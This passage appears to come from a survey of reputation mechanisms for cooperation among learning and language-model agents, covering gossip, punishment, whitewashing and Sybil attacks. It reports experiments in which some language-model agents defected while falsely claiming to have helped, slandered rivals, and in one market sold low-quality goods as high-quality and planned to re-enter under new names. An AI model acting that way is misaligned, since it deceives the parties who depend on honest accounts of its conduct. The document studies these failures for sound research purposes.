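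The result was sensitive to the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. Even with four rounds of memory, cooperation fell from 99% to 29% as that payoff rose from 1.20 to 1.26. Other features of the game made cooperation somewhat easier. A cooperator lost nothing by refusing to play a defector, since it earned zero either way. During training, agents could also compare their own payoffs with the population's average for the other action, which an independent learner would not know.

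If agents can leave freely and partners' histories are hidden, something else has to replace the opening defection as a deterrent to cheating. A marketplace could charge both agents a fee when they separate. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, cheating a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, so any fee above 1 removes the immediate gain from cheating and leaving, even if strangers cooperate at once. Pairs that stay together avoid the fee, but an agent that has been cheated must also pay it to leave.

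Limiting the pool of possible partners can also help agents cooperate. Son and colleagues placed 32 agents on networks and matched each agent with a random neighbour. On random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks with longer paths between agents did better, probably because the same pairs met more often. Such limits make it harder to escape a bad reputation, but they also give a defector's victims fewer alternatives.

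### Combining choice with punishment

A tit-for-tat agent can punish only by defecting, which makes it look like a defector itself. Dasgupta and Musolesi, in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, gave agents a separate punishing action. Groups of five learners played for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In some versions, agents used public reputations to choose a partner at the start of each episode. After each game, the partner, a bystander or both could punish a player.

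An agent's reputation accumulated over its lifetime. Cooperating raised it by 1, and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

Choosing partners by reputation wasn't enough to make agents punish defectors. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from its target. When the punisher of a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3, agents failed to learn to punish and no group converged to cooperation. When it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, every group learned to cooperate. Punishment takes only 3 points from the defector, so whoever runs the system would have to supply most of the reward.

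When punishment was profitable, agents learned to pick cooperators in nearly all interactions. Choosing partners also raised cooperation slightly when partners punished each other, and it dampened cycles in which defection grew and punishment then reduced it. When bystanders could punish, choice slowed learning a little. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned least, because agents had twice as many chances to punish and some of them kept punishing cooperators.

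Choice and reputation failed without this subsidy, which is surprising because Anastassacos and colleagues needed neither punishment nor extra rewards. One possible reason is the form of the record. An agent with 100 more cooperative acts than defections has a score of 100, and a single defection lowers it only to 99. In the earlier experiment, one defection changed everything others could see. The two experiments also differ in group size and in how long partners stay together, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

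### Crowding and exclusion

When everyone looks for the best partner, many agents may choose the same few. In the early phases of the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents that had cooperated attracted most of the picks but earned about as much as anyone else, because most of their partners exploited them. A designer can look for such exploitation by comparing how often agents are picked with how much they earn. In the later experiment with one observer per game, about ten different agents picked a typical unconditional cooperator in each episode at first, but only about four did by the end. When agents had only their own experience to go on, the number rose to 18 and then settled at about nine, in a population made up mainly of defectors.

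Crowding can produce large inequalities, but it fades once there are enough cooperators for everyone. Anastassacos and colleagues found the widest gaps while tit-for-tat was spreading, when unconditional cooperators already earned far more and defectors struggled to find agents to exploit. Ren and Zeng also saw inequality rise and then fall as cooperation spread, though it stayed higher where the temptation to defect was stronger. In the model by Anastassacos and colleagues, a popular agent can play any number of games in a round. A real supplier has limited capacity, and the agents it turned away would have to settle for less trustworthy partners.

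A single mistake is more likely to exclude an agent permanently when potential partners can refuse to play. In the original experiment, nobody could refuse, so an agent that defected by accident could choose a partner in the next round, cooperate, and have a clean record again. If others could refuse anyone whose last action was a defection, the agent might never get another game in which to restore its record. A strict minimum trust score can have the same effect.

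A longer record makes one mistake count for less. Occasional random choices also give excluded agents a way back. Anastassacos and colleagues had their agents pick partners at random 10% of the time, so even an agent that the others avoided could expect an invitation about once every ten rounds.

The cooperation rate can be high even when some agents are excluded. If a fifth of the agents can't find a willing partner, they play no games, so the share of games that end in cooperation can still be close to 100%. A marketplace should therefore also track how many agents go without partners, and for how long.

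## Reputation among language-model agents

The agents in earlier sections learned from rewards, often over very many encounters. Agents built on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, begin with ideas about fairness, cheating and what a bad reputation means, learned from a vast amount of human writing. They can explain a judgement in a sentence instead of sending a number. They can also adapt without retraining, because a designer can put the record of past encounters into the prompt, the text that a model reads before each decision.

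This makes language-model agents much quicker to cooperate. The Q-learners that Anastassacos and colleagues placed under stern judging had two million encounters per run and still mostly defected. In one of the experiments below, agents using one language model cooperated every time in a game of only 36 encounters. But it's harder to tell why a language model cooperates. It may have inferred that a good reputation is beneficial, or it may just have learned to be helpful.

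### Language models as judges of conduct

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) examined which assessment rules the models apply by default. They gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps or refuses to help another, for example with money or food. Each scenario included the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

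Nearly all the models rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad, as under the leading eight rules. Most also rated helping a bad recipient as good but differed on whether refusing one was acceptable, which puts them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing.

To see what these verdicts would do to cooperation, the researchers simulated 100 people who copy successful strategies, with b/c = 5 and reputations that everyone shares:

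| Assessment rule | Models with similar verdicts | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Simple standing | Newer versions in most families lean this way | 75% |
| Image scoring | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51% |
| Shunning | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, in part | 24% |

The ranking changes when people hold private opinions instead of sharing a record. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts then falls almost to zero, as it does under stern judging in other models with private opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts support only moderate cooperation, but it falls much less without a shared record.

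Small inconsistencies in a model's judgments can also greatly reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's verdicts looked close to the simple standing norm, yet they supported little cooperation because the model sometimes rated donors as good after they refused to help good recipients. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the topic of the scenario affected their judgments even more. A marketplace that used one of these models to judge agents might give two of them different reputations for the same conduct.

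Instructions don't reliably improve the norms that models use to judge others. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. With shared reputations, that is worse for a model that starts near simple standing. It would be an improvement for one that starts near shunning, or where opinions are private.

### Self-interested agents that gossip in words

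A model that judges other people sensibly may still behave badly when its own payoff is at stake. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a system called ALIGN. Nine agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. No pair meets twice, and only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then chooses one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a message in a log that all agents can read.

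The researchers described every agent in its prompt as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They also gave it a discount factor γ and told it that the game would continue indefinitely, though they stopped after 36 encounters. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs:

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
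| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In theory, helping can pay here only if γ is at least c/b, or 0.2. Agents alternate between donor and recipient, so a donor that always helps pays c now, receives b in its next encounter, and so on. That is worth

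(γb − c) / (1 − γ²),

which comes to 2 at γ = 0.5 and is negative at γ = 0.1. The thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which reasons in writing before it answers, put the value of cooperating at about 2 in one of its explanations. It and o4-mini followed the incentives closely. GPT-4o Mini helped almost regardless of them, so its high score is weak evidence that reputation works.

The agents' prompts included a hint that the recipient's message could affect how others treated them later, and instructions for checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium. The agents therefore didn't have to discover the value of a reputation, whereas Q-learners do. Without the equilibrium instructions, o4-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek still cooperated fully at γ = 0.99, but cooperation fell to 58% for Llama 4 Maverick and 46% for Kimi K2.

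Words helped mainly because the agents already agreed on what they meant. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. Q-learners have the same difficulty with labels of good and bad. When the researchers told the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, o4-mini's cooperation rose to 99%. Some other models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. Qwen3-235B reached only 36%, though its results varied widely between runs.

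Written gossip could also solve a problem in the theory. Zhu and colleagues prove their threshold using a strategy of helping everyone except agents that others have reported for defecting. If A refuses to help a known defector, an honest report of that refusal damages A's own reputation, which is the flaw in image scoring. The threshold of 0.2 still holds if donors disregard justified refusals, as under simple standing, and a message can explain that a refusal was justified. In ALIGN, however, the agent that was refused help writes the message, and it has little reason to defend the donor.

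In the proof, a recipient neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. In practice, most of the models withstood some lying. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else, and with most models the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. Letting donors describe their own conduct did more harm. The thinking version of DeepSeek and o4-mini stayed above 90% cooperation, but Qwen3-235B fell from 69% to zero and Llama 4 Maverick from 94% to 15%. Many donors using those last two models defected while claiming to have helped.

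Gossip also worked in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where low-quality goods were cheaper to produce and buyers posted reviews. With the thinking version of DeepSeek, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With o4-mini, the share was already 82% without reviews and hardly changed when they were added.

### Keeping scores and dropping connections

ALIGN's agents can't choose their partners. In RepuNet, a system by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, they can. After each encounter, an agent does the following:

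1. It writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score between −1 and 1. It also updates its view of its own reputation.
2. It decides whether to keep the partner as a connection for future encounters.
3. It decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom.
4. The listener rates how believable the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's own reputation. It then revises its score for the agent in question and may drop its connection to that agent.

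Twenty agents using GPT-4o Mini played three games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the proceeds. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the rates of cooperation at the end, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
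|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Scores without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without scores | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added very little. These agents could meet the same partners again and judge them first-hand, whereas ALIGN's agents could learn about a new partner only through gossip. The gossip was also mostly positive (about 90% in the energy-saving game), so it contained few warnings.

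Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with altruistic agents, and it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ten of the 20 agent prompts describe an altruistic and cooperative person, and the other ten describe a self-interested one. The other two games have a similar split.

Altruism alone wasn't enough to sustain cooperation, which fell to 9% without RepuNet. Altruists also can't account for all of the 93% cooperation rate with RepuNet. If all agents played equally often, the ten altruists could account for a rate of at most 50%, so most of the self-interested agents probably cooperated too, unless other agents had shut them out of most games. But the altruists may have been needed to start cooperation, as seeded agents were for Q-learners. Ren and colleagues didn't test a population of only self-interested agents.

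They also write that the agents determine reputations without human intervention. But their prompts tell agents to judge one another on trustworthiness, willingness to help, and competence, so the agents decided only how well each partner met criteria the designers had chosen.

### Why knowing whom to trust may not produce agreement

In both systems, an agent that distrusts its partner can simply refuse to help or leave. In a negotiation, the right response is less obvious. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each of the four honest agents had a private threshold, the value to it of having no deal, and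 every project allowed at least one deal that was worth more to each of them than its threshold.

The agents couldn't carry transcripts from one negotiation to the next, only a private trust score for each of the other parties. Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of updating it. The first adapts the beta reputation system:

1. After each negotiation, the agent reads the transcript and counts good and bad conduct by each party. Keeping a commitment is good, and going back on an endorsement without explanation is bad. Merely rejecting deals doesn't count as bad.
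2. Software turns the counts into shares, so that each negotiation adds one unit of evidence. Three good observations and one bad one become 0.75 and 0.25.
3. The software adds the new shares to the old totals, with a forgetting factor of 0.9, and computes the usual beta score.

A party with those shares in its first negotiation therefore goes from 0.5 to 0.58. In the other two methods, the agent gives each party a score z for the latest negotiation, based either on five fixed measures of obstruction or on its own criteria. It then updates its trust with the moving average T ← 0.7T + 0.3z.

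All three methods usually identified the saboteur. In the main setting, which had two hard bargainers among the honest parties, agents using the beta method ranked the saboteur last in roughly 90 to 95% of assessments. But no method significantly raised the rate of agreement when agents received the scores without advice on how to use them.

Agents then received the trust scores from those negotiations, along with instructions for using trust when proposing and voting. The effect was large for Grok 4.1 Fast in a second setting, which had only one hard bargainer. Without trust scores, its agents reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations in that setting.

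| How agents updated trust | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta method | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points |
| Set measures | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points |

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the agreement rate a model achieves and the highest rate it could achieve with the same trust scores under any instructions. Nobody can try every instruction, so the gains in the table are minimum estimates of the gap.

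The gap arises because spotting the saboteur doesn't change the deciding vote. If the saboteur rejects a deal, all four honest parties have to accept it for it to pass. Often a hard bargainer held out for better terms and the deal failed by that one vote, even when the bargainer trusted the proposer. These bargainers had usually identified the saboteur, but they almost never realised that its rejection made their own vote decisive. Some voted against the deal because they expected it to fail anyway, and their votes caused the failure.

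Suppose a bargainer's threshold is 67, the current deal is worth 77 to it, and it could hold out for one worth 92. Holding out is worthwhile only if its chance of getting the better deal is above (77 − 67)/(92 − 67), or 40%. A saboteur that blocks every deal lowers that chance, so recognising one should make the bargainer more willing to settle. When given instructions, Grok's bargainers gave this reason more often and accepted more honest offers.

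In the second setting, Grok agents with instructions reached agreement 68.5% of the time when they formed and used trust scores, whether by the beta method or their own criteria. They reached agreement 49% of the time when every party had a fixed trust score of 0.5, and 55.5% when the scores were random, so the instructions alone weren't enough to produce the higher rate.

It is unclear how far the gap extends to other models. In the main setting, Grok's gains from instructions were only 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't benefit significantly from the instructions in either setting, and often disregarded its trust scores when casting a decisive vote against a deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4-Mini already reached agreement about 95% of the time without trust scores, so they had little room to improve.

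### Lasting names and known endings

None of the three experiments hid agents' names or let agents change them. RepuNet stores each reputation under a name and an ID number, ALIGN's agents look up their partners by name in the public log, and the negotiating parties keep their identities for all 20 projects. ALIGN's version without gossip comes closest to anonymity, because agents keep their names but have no public record. In that version, seven of the eight models helped at most 8% of the time. SODE's private condition also leaves no record. Outside the laboratory, agents would need something like a registry to give them lasting names.

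Whether the agents expect the game to continue also matters. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment in which donors could see a recipient's name and reputation and give them part of their resources. The recipient received twice the amount given. The higher-scoring half of the agents survived into the next generation, and new agents received strategies from earlier ones. Each generation played twice so that every agent would be the recipient in a final round once.

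According to Zhu and colleagues, cooperation could emerge in this experiment but depended on favourable starting conditions. They also argue that cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a game with a known end. A donor in the last round gets nothing back for giving, so it should keep everything. A donor in the round before therefore can't expect a later reward for giving either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

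Zhu and colleagues tested later models on this point by telling ALIGN's agents that the game would last exactly 36 rounds. Names, gossip and payoffs stayed the same. Six of the eight models, including o4-mini and both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, helped at most 2% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick still helped 54% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 96%. Unlike in the 2024 experiment, no agents died out or inherited strategies.

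The prompts may have made the collapse more complete, because they told agents to reason backwards from the last round. Zhu and colleagues removed such hints only from the games they described as endless. Even those games had a hidden limit of 36 encounters, because nine agents form only 36 different pairs and no pair could meet twice. An agent could have worked this out by counting the names in the log, and by the researchers' own theory it should then have defected from the start.

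## When agents can drop a bad name and start again

The experiments described so far kept agents' names fixed, but online a cheat can usually escape a bad record by opening a new account, which researchers call whitewashing. Other agents can't tell a whitewasher from an honest newcomer, so they must either give cheats a fresh start or treat honest newcomers with suspicion. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation a population loses as a result.

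### Punishment with fixed and free names

In their model, M agents meet in random pairs each period and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner gets −1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the agents, so an agent stays for 1/α periods on average. With α = 0.1, that is ten periods, in which full cooperation would earn it 10. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier. Agents don't know when they will leave, so they can't plan to cheat safely in their last period.

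With fixed identifiers, punishing the offender is enough to sustain cooperation. Agents cooperate with newcomers and with anyone that followed the rule in the previous period, and defect on anyone that broke it. As under stern judging, punishing an offender counts as following the rule. Breaking the rule gains an agent 1 now, but if the agent is still there in the next period, which has probability 1 − α, it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, so α can be as high as 0.5. If agents make the wrong move with a small probability ε, the average payoff is still above 1 − 2ε.

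This arrangement fails when identifiers are free. An agent can defect, take a new name, and meet a partner that cooperates because the agent looks new. An agent that does this every period earns 2 each time. When α = 0.1, that comes to 20 over an average stay, twice what an honest agent earns.

The population could punish everybody instead. Suppose all agents cooperate until one defects, then all defect forever. A new name doesn't help the cheat, because cooperation has ended for every name. The cheat gains 1 once and loses 1 in each of the nine later periods it can expect. But an accidental defection has the same effect as a deliberate one. In a population of 1,000 with ε = 1%, about ten agents will defect by accident in the first period. Limiting the punishment to a few periods doesn't help much, since new accidents would keep restarting it.

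### Making newcomers pay their dues

The alternative is to make a new name worth less than an old one. In Friedman and Resnick's "pay your dues" strategy, veterans (agents with a record) sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A random signal visible to everyone determines whether newcomers pay these dues in the current period. Veterans always cooperate with each other, as do newcomers, and a newcomer that follows the rules becomes a veteran after one period. If an agent breaks the rules, others always defect against its old name, so it takes a new one and pays dues again.

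Let d be the share of periods in which dues apply. An agent that defects out of turn gains 1. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next period, but as a newcomer. If dues apply, this costs it 2 when it meets a veteran, which now defects on it. It costs 1 when it meets another newcomer, which it could have exploited as a veteran. Since a share α of its potential partners are newcomers, the average loss is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. Leaving out mistakes and assuming a large population, dues deter cheating if

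(1 − α) × d × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

The lowest d that works is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. For α = 0.1 this is 0.58, so veterans exploit 58% of the newcomers they meet.

Each defection lowers the total payoff by 1, so the average payoff is 1 minus the share of agents that defect. In a typical period, a share 1 − α of the agents are veterans, a share α of those meet a newcomer, and they defect if dues apply. Multiplying the three shares gives α/(2 − α), and the average payoff is

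1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share replaced each period | Average stay | Newcomers exploited when they meet a veteran | Average payoff | Loss per agent over its stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 periods | 52% | 0.990 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 10 periods | 58% | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 5 periods | 69% | 0.889 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 4 periods | 76% | 0.857 | 0.57 |

At α = 0.1, a newcomer expects to earn about −0.05 in its first period instead of 1. It later recovers about half of this loss by exploiting other newcomers. An agent that defects every period under a new name earns 0.947 per period, exactly as much as an honest one, so these dues are just high enough to remove the gain from changing names. Dues can be lower when help is worth more. With b = 5 and c = 1, the same calculation gives dues in 24% of periods, and about 2% of the gains from cooperation are lost.

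Friedman and Resnick point to similar customs among people. An eBay seller may wait for a newcomer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately. When people trade *Magic* cards, a trader without a reputation has to send a card first and hope the other reciprocates.

### Why no other rule does much better

Punishing newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful. The population could do slightly better, for example, by waiving the dues whenever nobody defected out of turn in the previous period. But with 1,000 agents and a 1% error rate, it would waive them in only about four of every 100,000 periods.

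Friedman and Resnick proved that no cleverer rule avoids the problem, even one that uses everything in the public record. For any α below 0.3 and any target above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches the target if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough that some keep happening.

The proof assumes a large population with regular accidents, where one more defection hardly changes how newcomers fare in the next period. An agent can therefore cheat, take a new name and expect to be treated like any other newcomer. To deter this, a veteran's future earnings must exceed a newcomer's by at least 1/(1 − α) on average, or 1.11 when α = 0.1.

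Only defections can create this gap, and each one lowers the two players' combined payoff by 1. The most efficient way to create it is for a veteran to defect on a newcomer, because the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, and both changes widen the gap. If a newcomer defects on another newcomer, the combined payoff falls by the same amount, but newcomers as a group lose only 1 and veterans gain nothing. For the same reason, having newcomers start with low stakes and build up trust slowly is less efficient. Friedman and Resnick then show that any average payoff above the limit leaves too few defections to create the required gap.

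The theorem gives the best outcome a population can reach, and agents may well do worse. As in the earlier models, permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and the proof does not show how learners would come to agree on dues.

### Dues in experiments and simulations

People do distrust newcomers when changing names costs nothing, though perhaps not enough. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) had students in Bonn play 20 rounds as buyers and sellers. A buyer could send a seller up to 10 units, which the experimenter tripled, and the seller decided how much to return. Buyers then rated sellers. In one version, sellers could erase their ratings at no cost and appear as new. Real newcomers also joined during the game, so buyers couldn't tell whether a seller who appeared new really was.

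| Version | Average amount sent | Buyers' average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, fixed names | 7.04 | 61% |
| Ratings, free name changes | 6.00 | 36% |
| No ratings | 5.16 | 16% |

Ratings probably still did some good when sellers could erase them, but the evidence is weak because each version had only eight sessions. Buyers sent an average of 4.88 to sellers that appeared new, but only 3.29 to those with one more bad rating than good. Of the sellers who reached that point, 86% erased their record. Opportunistic sellers earned more than fair ones when sellers could change names freely, but not when names were fixed. In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, by contrast, a cheat would gain nothing by starting again.

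The same difficulty appears in simulations. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated a file-sharing network in which agents switched to whichever strategy seemed to be doing best. Defectors changed their names after every transaction. The other agents reciprocated with agents they knew, and when they always helped strangers, cooperation failed completely. Never helping strangers worked if agents shared their records, but only if some unconditional cooperators were present at the start. Without shared records it failed, because honest agents refused each other at their first meeting and kept refusing afterwards.

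The most successful policy was to help strangers about as often as recent strangers had helped others. Each agent divides the number of services strangers recently provided by the number they consumed, and helps the next stranger with that probability. With counts of 3 and 7, the probability is 3/7, or 43%. It drops to 3/8 if that stranger receives help and rises to 4/7 if the stranger provides it. This policy worked with both shared and private records and almost eliminated whitewashing, as long as turnover was well below 10% per round.

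Friedman and Resnick's theorem is a reason to be cautious about that result. Once whitewashers are gone, strangers get good treatment again, so whitewashing should become profitable again. By default, the simulation's agents never tried a strategy at random, so one that had died out couldn't return. Learners that keep exploring would eventually rediscover whitewashing.

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that keeping whitewashers out causes a much larger loss of cooperation. In their evolutionary model, agents help partners with a good score, and with probability p they help partners whose score they don't know. If half the population starts with good scores, these agents can beat whitewashers only if p is below 0.5. Once the whitewashers are gone, the population achieves only a share p of full cooperation, so it loses more than half.

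The loss is greater mainly because Feldman and Chuang use image scoring, under which an agent that refuses to help a stranger loses its good score. In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, a veteran that collects dues from newcomers keeps its good standing. Designers who want agents to be wary of newcomers shouldn't lower the scores of agents that are.

### Charging for names

An entry fee can replace the dues. In Friedman and Resnick's game, an agent gains 1 by cheating, then must pay a fee F for a new name if it is still there in the next period. The fee deters cheating if its expected value, (1 − α)F, is at least 1, so F must be at least 1.11 when α = 0.1. Feldman and Chuang derive a similar condition for tit-for-tat players facing whitewashers. The fee for a new name must exceed the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, divided by the chance of another round.

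Unlike exploiting newcomers, charging them a fee destroys no value if the operator shares the proceeds among the agents already there. But a payout gives agents a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and agents that expect to leave soon won't get their money back. The operator can avoid this by keeping the fees or giving them to charity.

The bigger problem is that money isn't worth the same to everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's example, one unit of money is worth one unit of payoff to poor participants and 0.01 to rich ones. With α = 0.1, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 to each. A fee above 10 therefore keeps the poor out, but the rich will go on cheating unless the fee is at least 111. Dues have the same problem if some agents gain much more from the game than others.

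### One unreplaceable name per participant

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is for an intermediary to issue each participant at most one pseudonym per "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of forums. People can still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does, so honest participants choose the once-only pseudonym. Punishing the offender is then enough to deter defection, and newcomers no longer have to accept being defected against at first.

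The intermediary needs to know who is asking, but it doesn't have to learn which pseudonym they receive. A blind signature makes this possible:

1. The participant creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. The public key will be its pseudonym.
2. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a secret random factor, and sends the result to the intermediary in a request signed with its real identity.
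3. The intermediary checks that this participant has no pseudonym in the arena yet, and signs the disguised key without seeing the original.
4. The participant removes the factor. What remains is a valid signature on the pseudonym itself.

A toy version with the RSA method shows why the last step works. The intermediary publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder, which should give back the original number. Suppose the pseudonym is 5 and the secret factor is 2. The participant sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The intermediary signs this 7 and returns 28. Dividing by 2 gives 14, and 14³ = 2,744 does leave a remainder of 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28. (Real keys are hundreds of digits long.)

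The scheme has drawbacks. An intermediary can guess who is behind a new pseudonym that appears right after a request, so participants should wait a random time before using theirs. Someone might also borrow other people's identities to obtain more pseudonyms. A broad arena makes a bad record harder to escape, but it links activities that a person may want to keep apart, such as posts in a support group for alcoholics and sales at an auction.

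Because agents can't start again, the rule for judging conduct must also let them recover from mistakes. In Friedman and Resnick's model, an offender regains its standing after one period of punishment.

### Choosing a newcomer's score

When agents can replace their names, the score given to newcomers limits how much a bad record can hurt. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes setting this score as high as possible without making it worthwhile for agents to leave and rejoin under a new name. If agents lose nothing by rejoining, newcomers can't be better off than the agents with the worst records. EigenTrust follows this rule by giving both groups a score of zero.

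The designer has to compare what agents can expect to earn with and without their records, not just their scores. For example, if partners require a beta score above 0.8, an agent with 10 good encounters and 3 bad ones has a score of 0.73, well above a newcomer's 0.5. But it needs six more good encounters to pass the threshold, while a newcomer needs only four, so the agent gains by starting again. Because it can start again, an agent is never more than four good encounters away from being trusted, however badly it has behaved.

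*Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) proposes lowering the starting score as whitewashing becomes more common. The network estimates how common it is from departures, and counts an agent as a suspected whitewasher if it leaves with a score below what newcomers can expect. This method would miss a cheat that builds up a high score, commits one large fraud, and leaves before the bad rating arrives.

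### Testing a system with resets

A simple test is to calculate whether each account would be better off starting again as a new one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reports such a test on simulated researchers. A naive version of the score ranked an inactive newcomer at the 89th percentile, above an established strong researcher at the 75th, partly because it filled in missing data on the wrong scale. Even after the designers corrected the score, 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher under a new name.

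This test shows who has a reason to reset, but not what agents will learn to do. To find out, a designer can give learning agents an extra action that erases their record, and vary the penalty for using it. Wibral's experiment suggests measuring how often agents reset, what their record looks like when they do, whether those that reset earn more than those that don't, and how genuine newcomers fare. Agents should also keep exploring, so that whitewashing can return after it has died out.

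There seem to be no published experiments of this kind with Q-learners or other reinforcement learners. In the closest recent work, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. A seller made a profit of $4 on a high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one that it passed off as high-quality, and ratings were the only deterrent. When the researchers questioned sellers before they acted, about 63% of the responses showed an intention to shed a bad reputation by re-entering the market. Lei and colleagues mention that some sellers did so, but the 63% measures intentions, and the questions may have put the idea into the sellers' prompts.

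### When a new agent costs almost nothing

Friedman and Resnick already assumed that players can change names freely, so AI agents that are easy to create don't overturn their result, but they do make some of its conditions harder to meet. A company may create an agent for a single task and then delete it, which raises α. With the model's payoffs, one period of dues can't deter cheating once α exceeds about 0.38, even if veterans exploit every newcomer they meet. Waiting periods and lengthy registration also deter much less, because an owner loses very little while a program waits.

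Cheating may also be worth far more than in the model, where it always gains an agent 1. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a good reputation attracts more business, and so gives an agent more to steal. Let v be the value of the business that customers entrust to it, θ the share it could steal, f the fee it would earn honestly, and K the cost of starting again. Looking only at the current period, and leaving out the cost of doing honest work, it gains by cheating if

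(θ − f)v > K.

If θ = 0.5, f = 0.05 and K = 9, cheating brings an immediate gain once v is above 20. An agent entrusted with 100 would gain 36. As K approaches zero, so does the value of v above which cheating brings an immediate gain. The agent also loses future business, which may be enough to keep it honest, but this is less likely if it can rebuild its reputation quickly. A marketplace can require a deposit in proportion to v, so that the penalty grows with the gain from cheating. It can also limit how much business a newcomer may handle.

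Once-only pseudonyms need adjusting too. Limiting each agent to one name does little if an owner can copy the agent and request a name for the copy. The limit has to apply to the person or company behind the agents, which is also likely to stay in the market much longer than any of them. If all of an owner's agents shared one record, deleting an agent that cheated would no longer erase the record of its cheating. ERC-8004, a proposed registry standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives an agent a lasting identifier but, as Gatta and colleagues note, doesn't by itself tie it to an accountable owner.

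## When one actor can hold many names

An actor that can open new accounts can also keep its old ones and have them all rate one another, vouch for one another or outvote honest agents. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term "Sybil attack" for cases where one actor poses as many separate agents to influence a system. Such attacks weaken most of the scoring methods described so far, especially those that trust the majority of reports.

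### Why a network can't count its members

Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two online names belong to different participants. Without a trusted authority, the computer can either test the names itself or rely on names it has already accepted.

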